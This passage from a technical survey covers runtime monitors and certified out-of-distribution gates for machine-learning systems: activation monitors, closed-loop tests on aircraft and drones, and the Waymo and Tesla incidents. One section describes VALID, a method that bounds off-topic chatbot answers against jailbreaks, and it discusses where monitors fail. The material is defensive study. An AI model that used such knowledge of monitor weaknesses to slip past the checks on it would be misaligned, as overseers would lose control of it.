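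The certificate covers the averaged classifier, not the original one. The average has to be estimated from noisy copies of the input, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image. A gate that did the same for a camera taking 30 frames a second would have to run the network 300,000 times a second.

Their detector, DISTRO, puts a network that removes noise in front of the classifier and keeps ProoD's certified discriminator. Averaged over several outside sets, with CIFAR-10 inside, the results were:

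| Measure | ProoD | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, unaltered | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| AUC, attacked (0.01 per value) | 64.2% | 83.2% |
| AUC, guaranteed (0.01 per value) | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| AUC, reported as guaranteed by smoothing | 52.4% | 89.0% |
| FPR95, attacked (0.01 per value) | 86.5% | 34.6% |
| FPR95, guaranteed (0.01 per value) | 100% | 100% |

The noise remover made the attacks much less successful but did not improve the guarantee for changes of 0.01 per value, which comes entirely from the discriminator. DISTRO's true worst-case AUC could be anywhere from 59.5% to 83.2%.

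Because of how Franco and colleagues calculated it, the 89.0% mostly measures how well the averaged confidence separates *unaltered* insiders from unaltered outsiders. It is not a worst-case guarantee. They gave a score of 0 to every image with p of one half or less, where their theorem provides no bound, so an outsider without a certificate counts as one that the detector firmly rejects. They also used the upper bound as the score for insiders. Since the bound rises with p, it ranks images in the same order as p does.

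A proper guarantee would compare each insider's confidence with the highest confidence an outsider could reach within a fixed distance. This is possible even when p is below one half, because G changes slowly. With σ = 0.12, an outsider with p = 0.4 could reach 0.60 within a distance of 0.03, so its score should be 0.60 instead of 0.

Such figures can be checked against attack results, because a guaranteed AUC cannot be higher than the AUC under an attack that makes changes of the same size. For a retrained version of ATOM, the paper also lists a guaranteed AUC of 97.6% and an attacked AUC of 62.8%, both for changes of 0.01 per value. At least one of these numbers must be wrong.

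### Monitors built from recorded activations

Activation monitors also come with proofs, but these concern the opposite error. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons in a late layer were on or off for each correctly classified training image, and grouped these patterns by category. The monitor accepts the network's answer for a new image if the image's pattern differs from a recorded pattern for the category the network predicted in at most γ neurons.

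Forty neurons have about a trillion possible patterns, and 60,000 training digits can produce only a tiny fraction of them. Allowing up to two differences turns each recorded pattern into 821 accepted ones. On new digits, this reduced the share of images with a warning from 7.66% to 0.6%. The warnings also became more reliable, with 32% concerning a misread digit, up from 11%. But the network misread 1.19% of all the digits, so these figures imply that the monitor caught about 69% of the errors with exact matching and only 16% with two differences allowed.

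Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, recorded ranges of neuron activations instead of on-off patterns. In their small example, four training inputs of one category produce the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48) in two neurons. The smallest box around them runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The monitor accepts a new input that the network assigns to this category if both activations fall within those ranges. For real networks, a clustering algorithm first divides each category's activations into groups, and each group gets its own box. Checking an image takes less than a millisecond.

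These monitors accept every correctly classified training image by construction. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that every rejection is correct once no further input from a known category would enlarge the boxes. They acknowledge that an activation inside a box doesn't prove that the input belongs to a known category, because a new kind of object can produce one too, and they suggest running another detector in parallel.

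Real training sets are not large enough for the boxes to reach that point, so small changes in lighting can cause false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) addresses this with interval bound propagation. For each training image, the method computes the range of values every monitored neuron could take if each input value changed by up to Δ. It then builds the boxes or patterns to contain all those ranges. The paper proves that if the monitor rejects an input, no training image lies within Δ of it.

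The new monitor is guaranteed to accept every input within Δ of a training image. This prevents some false rejections but does not limit false acceptances. It can only increase them, because the new monitor accepts everything the old one did and more. If a training image lies outside the certified domain, the monitor provably accepts that image and everything within Δ of it.

Cheng tried the method on a laboratory race track, where a network chose waypoints from camera images. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. This was measured on those scenes, and the theorem does not guarantee it. Some other monitors had no false alarms, but they hardly ever raised a warning.

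Papers on activation monitors often call this kind of guarantee "sound", meaning that every warning is genuine. A gate is sound in the converse sense, that every input that warrants a warning gets one.

### Limiting what a language model can answer

A certificate can hold for every possible input if it limits the system's output instead. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, developed one for chatbots that should keep to a single subject. Their method, VALID, uses a general language model L and a small guide model G trained only on text about that subject. L proposes an answer y to the user's prompt x, and the system releases it only if

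L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where N is the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words) and k is a constant. If the test fails, L tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer.

Any answer that passes has a probability of at most 2^(kN)G(y) on each try. Over T tries, the probability that the system gives this particular answer is therefore at most

2^(kN) · T · G(y), for every prompt.

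No jailbreak can raise this limit, because the guide does not take the prompt as input. If k is 5, the system makes one try, and an off-topic answer has 20 tokens to which the guide gives a probability of 0.001 each, the limit is (32 × 0.001)²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If the guide instead gives each token a probability of 0.1, as it might for an answer on the right subject, the limit exceeds 1 and has no effect.

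Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer news and medical questions. With k set to reject 10% of on-topic answers, at least 95% of the off-topic test answers had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three cases. For the medical system, they also chose k so that every off-topic test answer had a limit of at most 10⁻⁵, which rejected 15% of on-topic answers. On a medical benchmark, the share of questions that the system answered correctly without rejecting the answer fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ instead, it fell to 47.7%.

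Each of these limits applies to a single answer. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a system that receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. But if the list of forbidden answers has 1,000 entries, the limits add up to 10⁻⁶ per request, which allows about 315 forbidden answers a year.

The real set of forbidden answers is far larger than any list, since every off-topic sentence has countless paraphrases. Adding the limits over all forbidden answers of N tokens gives

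2^(kN) · T · (the guide's total probability for those answers).

For k = 5, N = 20 and one try, the multiplier is about 10³⁰. The sum is useful only if the guide produces a forbidden answer of that length less than once in 10³⁰ attempts, a rate too low to confirm by sampling. In practice, Emde and colleagues certify a finite test set, so protection against other off-topic answers depends on how well the guide generalises.

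VALID also doesn't determine whether the prompt itself is inside the certified domain. In the VALID paper's example, a tax chatbot could answer "Once a year" to a question about how often to shower. The guide would score the answer as plausible because it correctly answers a question about tax returns.

### Checking the whole outside

Developers cannot practically certify an image detector on every outside image by certifying small regions, although this is possible in principle. A region that allows each colour value to change by 0.01 in either direction covers at most a fiftieth of that value's range, so filling the space of 3,072-value images would take at least 50³⁰⁷², or about 10⁵²¹⁹, regions. Even if outside images filled only a minute part of that space, there would still be too many regions to certify.

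A verifier could cover larger sets of inputs at once, but someone would have to describe those sets mathematically. For a take-off network certified up to Mach 0.4, a verifier might well be able to prove that a learned detector rejects every input with a higher Mach number. However, the gate could compare the Mach number with 0.4, which is exact and needs no detector. In a similar example from Cheng and colleagues' 2023 requirements, a driving system is approved only for Munich. A detector that uses camera images is unlikely to distinguish Munich from other German cities, but a satellite navigation receiver can check directly whether the vehicle is inside the city boundary, within the receiver's margin of error.

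The dilemma is less severe when developers have the description but the gate cannot evaluate it in use. For example, the image generator that Katz and colleagues built for a taxiing aircraft turns a position into a picture. Developers could join such a generator to a detector and try to prove that the detector rejects every picture generated from a position outside the permitted range. This proof would add something a range check could not, because in use the gate would have only the picture and could not check the position directly. Like Katz and colleagues' steering proof, it would cover only pictures that the generator can produce.

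## Simulation and flight tests of gated systems

Tests on stored images measure how often a gate errs, but not how those errors affect the vehicle that depends on it. Four studies have examined gates as parts of larger systems: simulated vehicles with proved controllers, a taxiing aircraft, a runway detector, and a drone that looks for people on a landing pad. None of them had a gate's decision change the path of a real vehicle.

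### One monitor for each assumption of a proof

A safety proof usually rests on several assumptions, and often no single instrument can check them all. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate monitor for each assumption. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds, and the product of these estimates is the confidence that the system is inside the certified domain.

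The tests used two simulated vehicles steered by neural networks. The mountain car, a standard toy problem, has a weak engine and must rock its way out of a valley within 110 steps. Its proof assumes a suitable combination of starting position and sensor noise, and the gentler of two possible slopes. The underwater vehicle inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. Its proof assumes a suitable position and heading, and motion that follows the verified model. In about a third of the runs a fin got stuck, which broke the assumption about motion.

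For each vehicle, one monitor simulates many guesses about the hidden state, weights them by how well they fit the sensor readings, and outputs the total weight of the guesses that satisfy the assumption. The other monitor checks whether the verified model could have produced the last few readings.

A gate that accepts whenever the confidence is high enough needs that confidence not to be exaggerated. Suppose the product of the two outputs is x. Neither output can exceed 1, so each must be at least x. If the monitors' outputs differ from the true probabilities by at most e₁ and e₂, the assumptions hold with probabilities of at least x − e₁ and x − e₂. If they are also independent once the product is known, both hold with a probability of at least

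(x − e₁)(x − e₂), provided that x is larger than e₁ and e₂.

For perfectly calibrated monitors, this bound is x². At a confidence of 0.5 it guarantees only 0.25, so the confidence could be too high by 0.25, which is the largest gap it allows. At 0.9 it guarantees 0.81.

This gap comes from the proof rather than the monitors. If the monitors' outputs multiply to x and one output is M, the other is x/M. The average of M times the average of 1/M is at least 1, so under the same assumptions, if the monitors are perfectly calibrated, the true probability is at least x. With calibration errors e₁ and e₂, the product exceeds the true probability by at most e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂. If both errors are 0.1, this limit is 0.19, while the original bound gives 0.35.

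The bound also applies to safety. The proof shows that the system is safe whenever both assumptions hold, so safety is at least as probable as both assumptions holding together.

Real monitors were not calibrated well enough for a useful guarantee. On the mountain car, their largest calibration errors were 0.16 and 0.32, so even the tighter limit on the overconfidence of the product of their confidences is 0.43. The product's measured overconfidence about the assumptions was 0.21. The product can also be wrong when the assumptions are not independent. If two assumptions each hold half the time but never together, the product is 0.25, while the true probability that both hold is zero.

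Ruchkin and colleagues collected 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle. They compared five ways of combining the monitors' outputs, including some fitted to joint data from both monitors. For predicting safety, all five had an AUC above 70% on the car and above 80% on the underwater vehicle. Simply multiplying the outputs gave 78% and 82%, compared with 70% and 80% for the better single monitor. For predicting whether the assumptions held, which is the gate's own task, multiplying gave 89% and 82%. These figures do not give a false-acceptance rate.

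When the assumptions failed, the car was still safe 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6% of the time. Rejecting those safe runs is a false alarm only if the monitor is meant to predict safety.

Ruchkin and colleagues also recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. On the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's overconfidence about safety. On the car, that overconfidence stayed at about 0.18 because one monitor's estimates became less cautious where its confidence was above 90%, which are the cases a gate would accept. The researchers suggest using such confidence as an early warning and leaving the final decision about safety to something else.

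### A guard on a taxiing network

In Boeing's experimental taxiing system, a network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's heading error and distance from the centreline. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) added a guard that reads the values of neurons in three of the network's late layers.

To find the guard's rules, researchers ran the network on 5,554 test images and marked every estimate that was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. A decision-tree algorithm then searched for conditions on the neurons that only the bad estimates met. One rule with eight conditions matched 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. The guard rejects an image that matches any of the selected rules.

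The evaluation tested the guard on 11,108 images that had not been used to produce its rules. Păsăreanu and colleagues kept only rules that matched more than a certain number of images, but do not state how they chose that number. If they tuned it on the evaluation images, the results are somewhat too favourable.

The guard accepted 9,125 images, or 82%. For the analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted headings into three ranges and positions into five. On accepted images, the network predicted the right heading range 76% of the time, up from 70% on all images. For position, accuracy rose from 62% to 66%.

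The guard still accepted most of the images that the network got wrong. The network gave the wrong heading range for 3,333 images, and the guard rejected 1,143 of them, about a third. It also rejected 840 images for which the network gave the right heading range. It rejected only about a quarter of the images with position errors. When the aircraft was far to the left, the network placed it in the centre range in 38% of all images and in 32% of accepted ones.

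To estimate the guard's effect on taxiing, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network reports each range for each true range. Katz and colleagues' taxiing proof had used an image generator instead. A model checker combined the table with simple models of the aircraft and its controller. The guard lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far.

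After a rejection, the modelled system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, so the chance of an abort is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. But the system takes consecutive pictures from almost the same place, so a shadow on the taxiway that triggers the guard once will probably trigger it again. At the extreme, if all ten attempts always gave the same result, the system would abort 17.9% of the time.

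The analysis also assumes that images seen in use follow the same distribution as the evaluation images, so it provides no evidence about natural or adversarial shift. The guard is meant to detect images outside the model scope, and it would reject an image from outside the certified domain only if that image matched a rule.

### Three gates around a runway detector

Dario and colleagues combined their cone check, which ignored the weather, with two other gates. An image check measures brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the grey levels are), and rejects an image if any value is extreme compared with the training images. After the network has run, a box monitor checks whether values computed near the network's output fall within ranges recorded for correct detections.

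Dario and colleagues describe the result with three numbers, each a share of all images:

- *Safety gain*: the network was wrong and a gate rejected the image.
- *Residual hazard*: the network was wrong and the gates accepted the image.
- *Availability cost*: the network was right and a gate rejected the image.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that did not appear in training. The network's output counted as wrong if it missed the runway, outlined it too inaccurately, or reported one that was not there. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

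| Gates | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| cone check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| image check | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| box monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| cone check and box monitor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| all three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three gates cut the residual hazard almost in half, largely by rejecting 41% of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have lowered it to 12.0%. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three gates accepted, and adding the image check to the other two gates did not reduce that share.

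These measures penalize the cone check for correct rejections. About a fifth of the test images lay outside the cone, so the check was right to reject them. The network still handled 78% of them correctly, close to its 80% rate inside the cone, and the table counts the rejection of those correct detections as lost availability.

Dario and colleagues then corrupted all 2,212 images in five ways at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the cone check could not detect the change, and they tested only the other two gates. The results for frosted blur and Gaussian noise were very different:

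| Corruption | Errors without gates | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frosted blur, light | 27.2% | 18.4% | 21.8% | 27% |
| frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 27.5% | 21.4% | 41% |
| frosted blur, heavy | 40.7% | 10.1% | 46.0% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise, light | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | almost none accepted |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 60.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | none accepted |
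| Gaussian noise, heavy | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | none accepted |

The gates produced the zeros for Gaussian noise only by rejecting practically every image, including those the network still handled correctly. With medium or heavy frosted blur, the network was wrong more often on accepted images than on all images. The image check rejected about 19% of clean images and about the same share of those with light or medium frosted blur, so it hardly responded to blur at those levels.

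The approval in this example excludes fog altogether, so every foggy image is outside the certified domain and accepting one is a false acceptance. In the same data, the two gates accepted 53% of images with light fog, 19% with medium fog and 4% with heavy fog. The network was wrong on only 24% of the lightly fogged images, so falsely accepting them may do little harm.

Dario and colleagues consider many rejections acceptable for corrupted images, because such conditions are rare, but they conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. Cheng, writing about automated driving, gives 1% as an example of an unacceptable false-alarm rate. At 30 frames a second, that would be 18 false alarms a minute.

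### Drone flights over an airfield

The German Aerospace Center has tested range checks and image measures in flight. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 flights over an airfield in October 2022. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land while people are on the pad. The drone's camera and an object detector were used to detect people, represented by mannequins.

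The ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, all within a set area. The team deliberately flew six of the flights outside these limits, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

The drone recorded 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random 587 of them. The network's precision, the share of its detections that were mannequins, was 0.74. Its recall, the share of mannequins it found, was 0.51. On the labelled images inside the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

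This is good evidence that the limits affected the network's performance, much more than the landing cone affected the runway detector's. The size of the improvement depends on how the team planned the flights, and an operator who seldom left the ODD would gain much less from the same checks. The network still missed about one mannequin in eight inside the ODD.

The gate calculates height above ground by subtracting the terrain map's elevation from the satellite-navigation altitude, so its safety margin would have to cover the errors in both.

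On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape over the lens blurred the picture. The planned altitude, speed and camera angle were within the limits, so the range checks gave no reason to reject the images. Torens and colleagues compared the same four image measures that Dario and colleagues later used. Brightness, saturation and entropy were about the same as on normal flights. The edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 on the comparison flights, so any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups.

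The result is clear, but it covers only one strength of blur over one airfield. Torens and colleagues found the gap by analysing the recorded images, so they did not test a threshold chosen beforehand. Dario and colleagues' results show that weaker or different blur can pass a check built on the same measures.

The monitors ran on board but had no connection to the autopilot. One flight controller flew the drone while another supplied the monitors with sensor data, and an operator on the ground watched the results on a video stream. The flights therefore did not test whether a pilot or an automatic system could take over safely after a rejection.

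### Predicting an exit or a collision

A gate that rejects an input only after the system has left its domain may not allow enough time to respond. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, propose learning a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain. They tried it in an automated driving case study.

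The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes an approach in which a simulator runs the system many times and a formal specification determines which runs were acceptable. A decision tree then learns to predict whether a run is acceptable from what the system could observe. The specification can refer to events that the sensors do not detect, because the simulator records them.

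Simulation supplies examples from inside and outside the operational design domain (ODD), but all the monitor's examples of leaving the domain are simulated, so its error rate on a real road could be quite different. Torfah and Seshia define the ODD as the conditions under which using the learned component does not endanger the system. A monitor trained on that definition could accept a place or weather condition that the system's approval excludes.

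Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, do not use novelty as the warning sign. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. With many of the changed settings, the motion became very unlike the training runs but the pole stayed safely upright, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would have stopped a working system.

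Unlike the cart, Ruchkin and colleagues' vehicles were usually unsafe once the assumptions failed. This is probably because their domain came from a search for conditions under which the safety proof succeeded, whereas the cart's domain was whatever had happened in training. Leaving the domain is a better warning of danger when engineers have set its boundary with safety in mind.

To monitor safety directly, Lin and colleagues predict a vehicle's next five positions and calculate its smallest clearance from any obstacle beyond the required distance. The monitor raises an alarm if this predicted clearance is less than a margin Cₜ. Once the true clearance is known, the monitor adjusts the margin using

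δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here eₜ is 1 if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin and 0 otherwise. A smaller δₜ means a larger margin. With the paper's settings of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each such failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance when one prediction in ten fails.

This works under any change in the data. After T steps, the share of failures is at most δ + (δ + γ)/(γT), which is 0.1 + 21/T here. The limit is about 20.5% for a run of 200 steps and comes within one percentage point of the 10% target after 2,100 steps.

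However, the limit applies to an average over time, so all the failures can occur together when the car enters unfamiliar conditions. A collision may also end the run before the margin has adapted. Even in a long run, the guarantee allows some missed collisions because the target is a fixed share of wrong predictions.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated cars. In one test, where the steering system had lost five of its 21 laser distance readings, a monitor with no margin caught 48% of upcoming violations and one with an ordinary conformal margin caught 56%. Their full method, which also retrains the position predictor on its large errors, caught a larger share than the alternatives in nearly all cases. The monitor was given error-free data on the car's state, the map and the obstacles. On a real vehicle, the only source of that data may be the same camera or laser scanner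 that has become unreliable.

Direct monitoring could help decide how urgently to respond when a gate rejects an input, but it does not check whether the approval applies.

### What a rejection costs

When a gate rejects an input, a fallback takes over, and the fallback has its own risks. Let h be the average harm when the network is wrong and nobody notices, and r the average harm when the fallback takes over. Using the runway figures and treating images separately, the average harm per image is 0.202h without gates and 0.105h + 0.408r with all three. The three gates together therefore reduce harm only if r is less than about 24% of h. For the box monitor alone, the limit is about 38%, because a larger share of its rejections are images the network gets wrong.

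The German Aerospace Center's plan uses a human pilot who can see the camera image as the fallback. Torens and colleagues note that a false detection of a person on the pad, which also stops the automatic landing, is harmless only while there is another place to land, a pilot to ask, or time to hover. They warn that many such detections at once could amount to a denial-of-service attack. A gate that wrongly rejects inputs would have the same effect. If the learned function is essential and has to stay off after the gate's first rejection, the aircraft may rarely complete its mission.

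*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses systems with no fallback that is safe everywhere. If a delivery drone's obstacle detector fails, the drone could land, but there may be a busy road below. Its controller therefore needs to check, before any failure, that the drone can still reach a safe place without the detector.

Their controller recalculates two plans at every step, one for the normal task and a fallback that reaches a safe area using only instruments assumed to keep working. Both plans must begin with the same action. If the monitor rejects the camera's estimate one step later, the vehicle has already taken the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the rest.

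In one simulation, a drone had to cross a stretch of ground where landing was unsafe. The controller slowed down and stayed within reach of a landing place on the near side until it found a plan that could reach the far side. A version that looked for a landing place only after losing its vision came down in the unsafe area. Both versions had a perfect monitor, so the difference in outcome came entirely from the planning. The precaution makes the flight take longer even when nothing fails.

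For a real monitor, Sinha and colleagues use example runs in which the vision system failed. From each run, they take the first moment when its error exceeded what the controller can tolerate. This keeps the examples independent. With A such failures, the probability of missing a failure in a new run is at most

δ + 1/(A + 1) + the total variation distance between the old and new failures.

If δ is 5% and there are 99 examples, the limit on missed errors of the vision system is 6%, provided new failures follow the same distribution as the old ones. This limit does not cover false acceptances of inputs outside the certified domain.

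Sinha and colleagues also simulated an aircraft whose vision network had learned to taxi only in clear morning weather. When rain began after 20 seconds, the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs that had no fallback. Developers could collect such failures in a simulator and use them to calibrate the monitor for rain. If the next failure came from snow and looked completely different, the distance in the formula could be as large as 1, and the limit would exclude nothing.

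## Deployed systems and what regulators require

Robotaxis already carry passengers without a driver, under a written operational design domain (ODD) that a regulator has approved. Most public evidence on how they handle the limits of their domain comes from recalls and crash investigations, which describe particular failures in detail but rarely show how common they are. In a well-documented case from 2026, cars operated by the US robotaxi company Waymo repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

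### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the 3,871 automated driving systems capable of driverless freeway trips.

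The remedy was a software update that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one. Freeway trips resumed on June 25.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

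California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. A DMV spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present, and a car that apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and its only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways. Waymo says the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

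The June filing attributes the defect to giving other freeway hazards too much priority "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If a car does not recognize a closure, a gate has no basis for rejecting the situation, whereas a car that recognizes the closure but enters it to avoid something else has detected the condition and then made a bad driving decision. Waymo classes the Phoenix events as failures to recognize the closure, but the filing does not divide the seven May events between the two causes.

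Waymo's flood recall in May is a clearer example of a system detecting a hazard but responding badly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a higher-speed road could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable, then slow down without stopping. A better flood detector alone would not have fixed this defect. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA.

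### Was a closed lane outside the domain?

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the domain that the California DMV approved in November 2025. Within a mapped area, it includes freeways, all speed limits, all hours, and all weather except when snow or ice has widely accumulated on the road. It does not mention construction or lane closures. This most naturally means that a freeway with a closed lane was inside the domain and the cars mishandled it. A gate that checked every listed condition perfectly would have accepted these trips, and none would have been a false acceptance.

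The statement could arguably be read as excluding closed lanes, since it covers roads and areas "accessible for ride-hailing" and a closed lane is not accessible to ordinary traffic. It also allows Waymo to restrict operations around certain road features, so the company's own limits at a given moment can be narrower than the approved domain. But the DMV based its public explanation on the danger to workers and did not allege that the cars had left their domain.

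Like the novelty data described by Kaakai and colleagues, the closures count as inside the domain only because the list that defines it has no entry for them. If Waymo added "no closed lanes" to its list, the same events would become false acceptances. The gate would also have to recognize closures, which at least some of the cars failed to do.

California instead excluded freeways. A car can check whether it is on a freeway with a map and a satellite-navigation receiver, allowing for position errors where an ordinary street runs beside one. This makes the check much more dependable, but it also rules out every freeway trip that would have met no lane closure. For planned roadwork, a car could check a road authority's closure schedule without relying on its cameras. That check would depend on the schedule's accuracy and would miss a lane that police had just closed after a crash.

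### Driver assistance on the wrong kind of road

In an earlier case, the system was plainly outside its intended conditions. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's instructions said automatic steering was meant for limited-access highways, but this highway had cross traffic.

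In 2017, the US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on a collision between a truck and a Tesla using Autopilot. The board blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver use it in ways that conflicted with Tesla's guidance. It recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

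The manual restricted Autopilot to limited-access highways, but the car did not enforce the restriction. An automatic check would have been fairly simple, because digital maps can distinguish these highways from roads with crossings. The investigation showed that Autopilot could operate outside its intended roads, but not how often it did. Most such trips presumably ended without a crash, so crash investigators had no reason to examine them.

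### Why incident reports do not give an error rate

Calculating a false-acceptance rate requires a count of all outsiders, but incident reports contain only the accepted ones that somebody noticed. If a fleet meets n situations outside its domain, the gate accepts a share f of them, and people notice a share h of those acceptances, the expected number of reports is

R = n × f × h.

Eleven reports could come from 1,000 outside situations with f = 11% and h = 10%, or from 110,000 outside situations with f and h both at 1%. The reports alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, and the most harmless acceptances are the least likely to be reported.

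The Waymo figures have the same gap even if closures count as outside the domain. The spring and autumn totals add up to 24 events, but the June filing also mentions uncounted "other events". The filings also don't give the number of closures that the cars avoided. Twenty-four entries would be a failure rate of 1% if the cars encountered 2,400 closures, but 0.01% if they encountered 240,000.

Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is true, the cars could often misjudge closures, as long as few of their entries into closed areas end in a crash.

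Crashes can go unrecorded, and it is even harder to count the times a system is used on the wrong road without harm. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it reported that Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Only about 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment.

To estimate f, an operator would have to record the gate's decisions continuously, including acceptances, along with the software version and the readings behind each decision. The operator would also have to determine afterwards whether each situation was inside the domain, using evidence that the gate did not use. For road closures, investigators could compare the cars' position records with the road authority's log to count both the closures that cars approached and those they entered, whether or not anyone complained.

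For conditions that no log records, reviewers need random samples. Suppose a gate accepts 990,000 stretches of driving and rejects 10,000. Reviewers find 10 stretches outside the certified domain in a random sample of 10,000 accepted ones, and 200 in a random sample of 1,000 rejected ones. That suggests the gate accepted about 990 outside stretches and rejected about 2,000, so f, the share of outside stretches it accepted, is about 990/2,990, or 33%. This estimate is imprecise because it relies on a count of only 10. Even if the figure of 2,000 were exact, the 95% interval for f would run from about 19% to 48%. Reviewers should also draw the stretches from many different trips.

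Reviewing only the rejected inputs can show that a domain is too narrow. In the take-off example from Kaakai and colleagues, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the limit of Mach 0.4. If the designers meant to include those aircraft, repeated rejections would reveal the mistake. But this review would miss the errors that matter most, because a condition missing from the domain's definition, such as lane closures, causes no rejections.

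### Aviation requirements

Objective EXP-05 in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning is to monitor the system's inputs against both the range and the distribution of the operating parameters. Objective DA-02 is for applicants to include out-of-distribution detection in the requirements for the learned component.

Checking the range of inputs and checking their distribution require different methods. Suppose a landing aid's limit is 3.8 degrees, and 2% of the test approaches were steeper than 3.6 degrees. If the network fails on 10% of these steep approaches and 1% of the others, its average failure rate in the test is about 1.2%. At an airport where half the approaches are that steep, the rate is 5.5%, even though every approach is within the permitted range. A range check works on a single input, but detecting this change in the mix requires a record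 of many approaches.

EASA moved from guidance toward formal rules in November 2025, when it opened a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, for public comment. Industry has been preparing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In 2023, Kaakai and colleagues described the standard as still in development and presented their own work as one of its cornerstones.

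Their scheme gives the learned model a separate domain from the component that contains it. In the take-off example, the component's domain extends below sea level, where there is too little data to train a model, so the model's domain starts at zero. The component still has to handle an aircraft at −500 feet, but it must not pass that input to the model. A gate that used the component's limits would let the input through, so engineers have to state which of the two domains each gate enforces.

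Kaakai and colleagues also include the system's health among the conditions that can define a domain. An approval might require every sensor to be working, which would put the drone flight with tape over the lens outside the domain.

### Road-vehicle requirements

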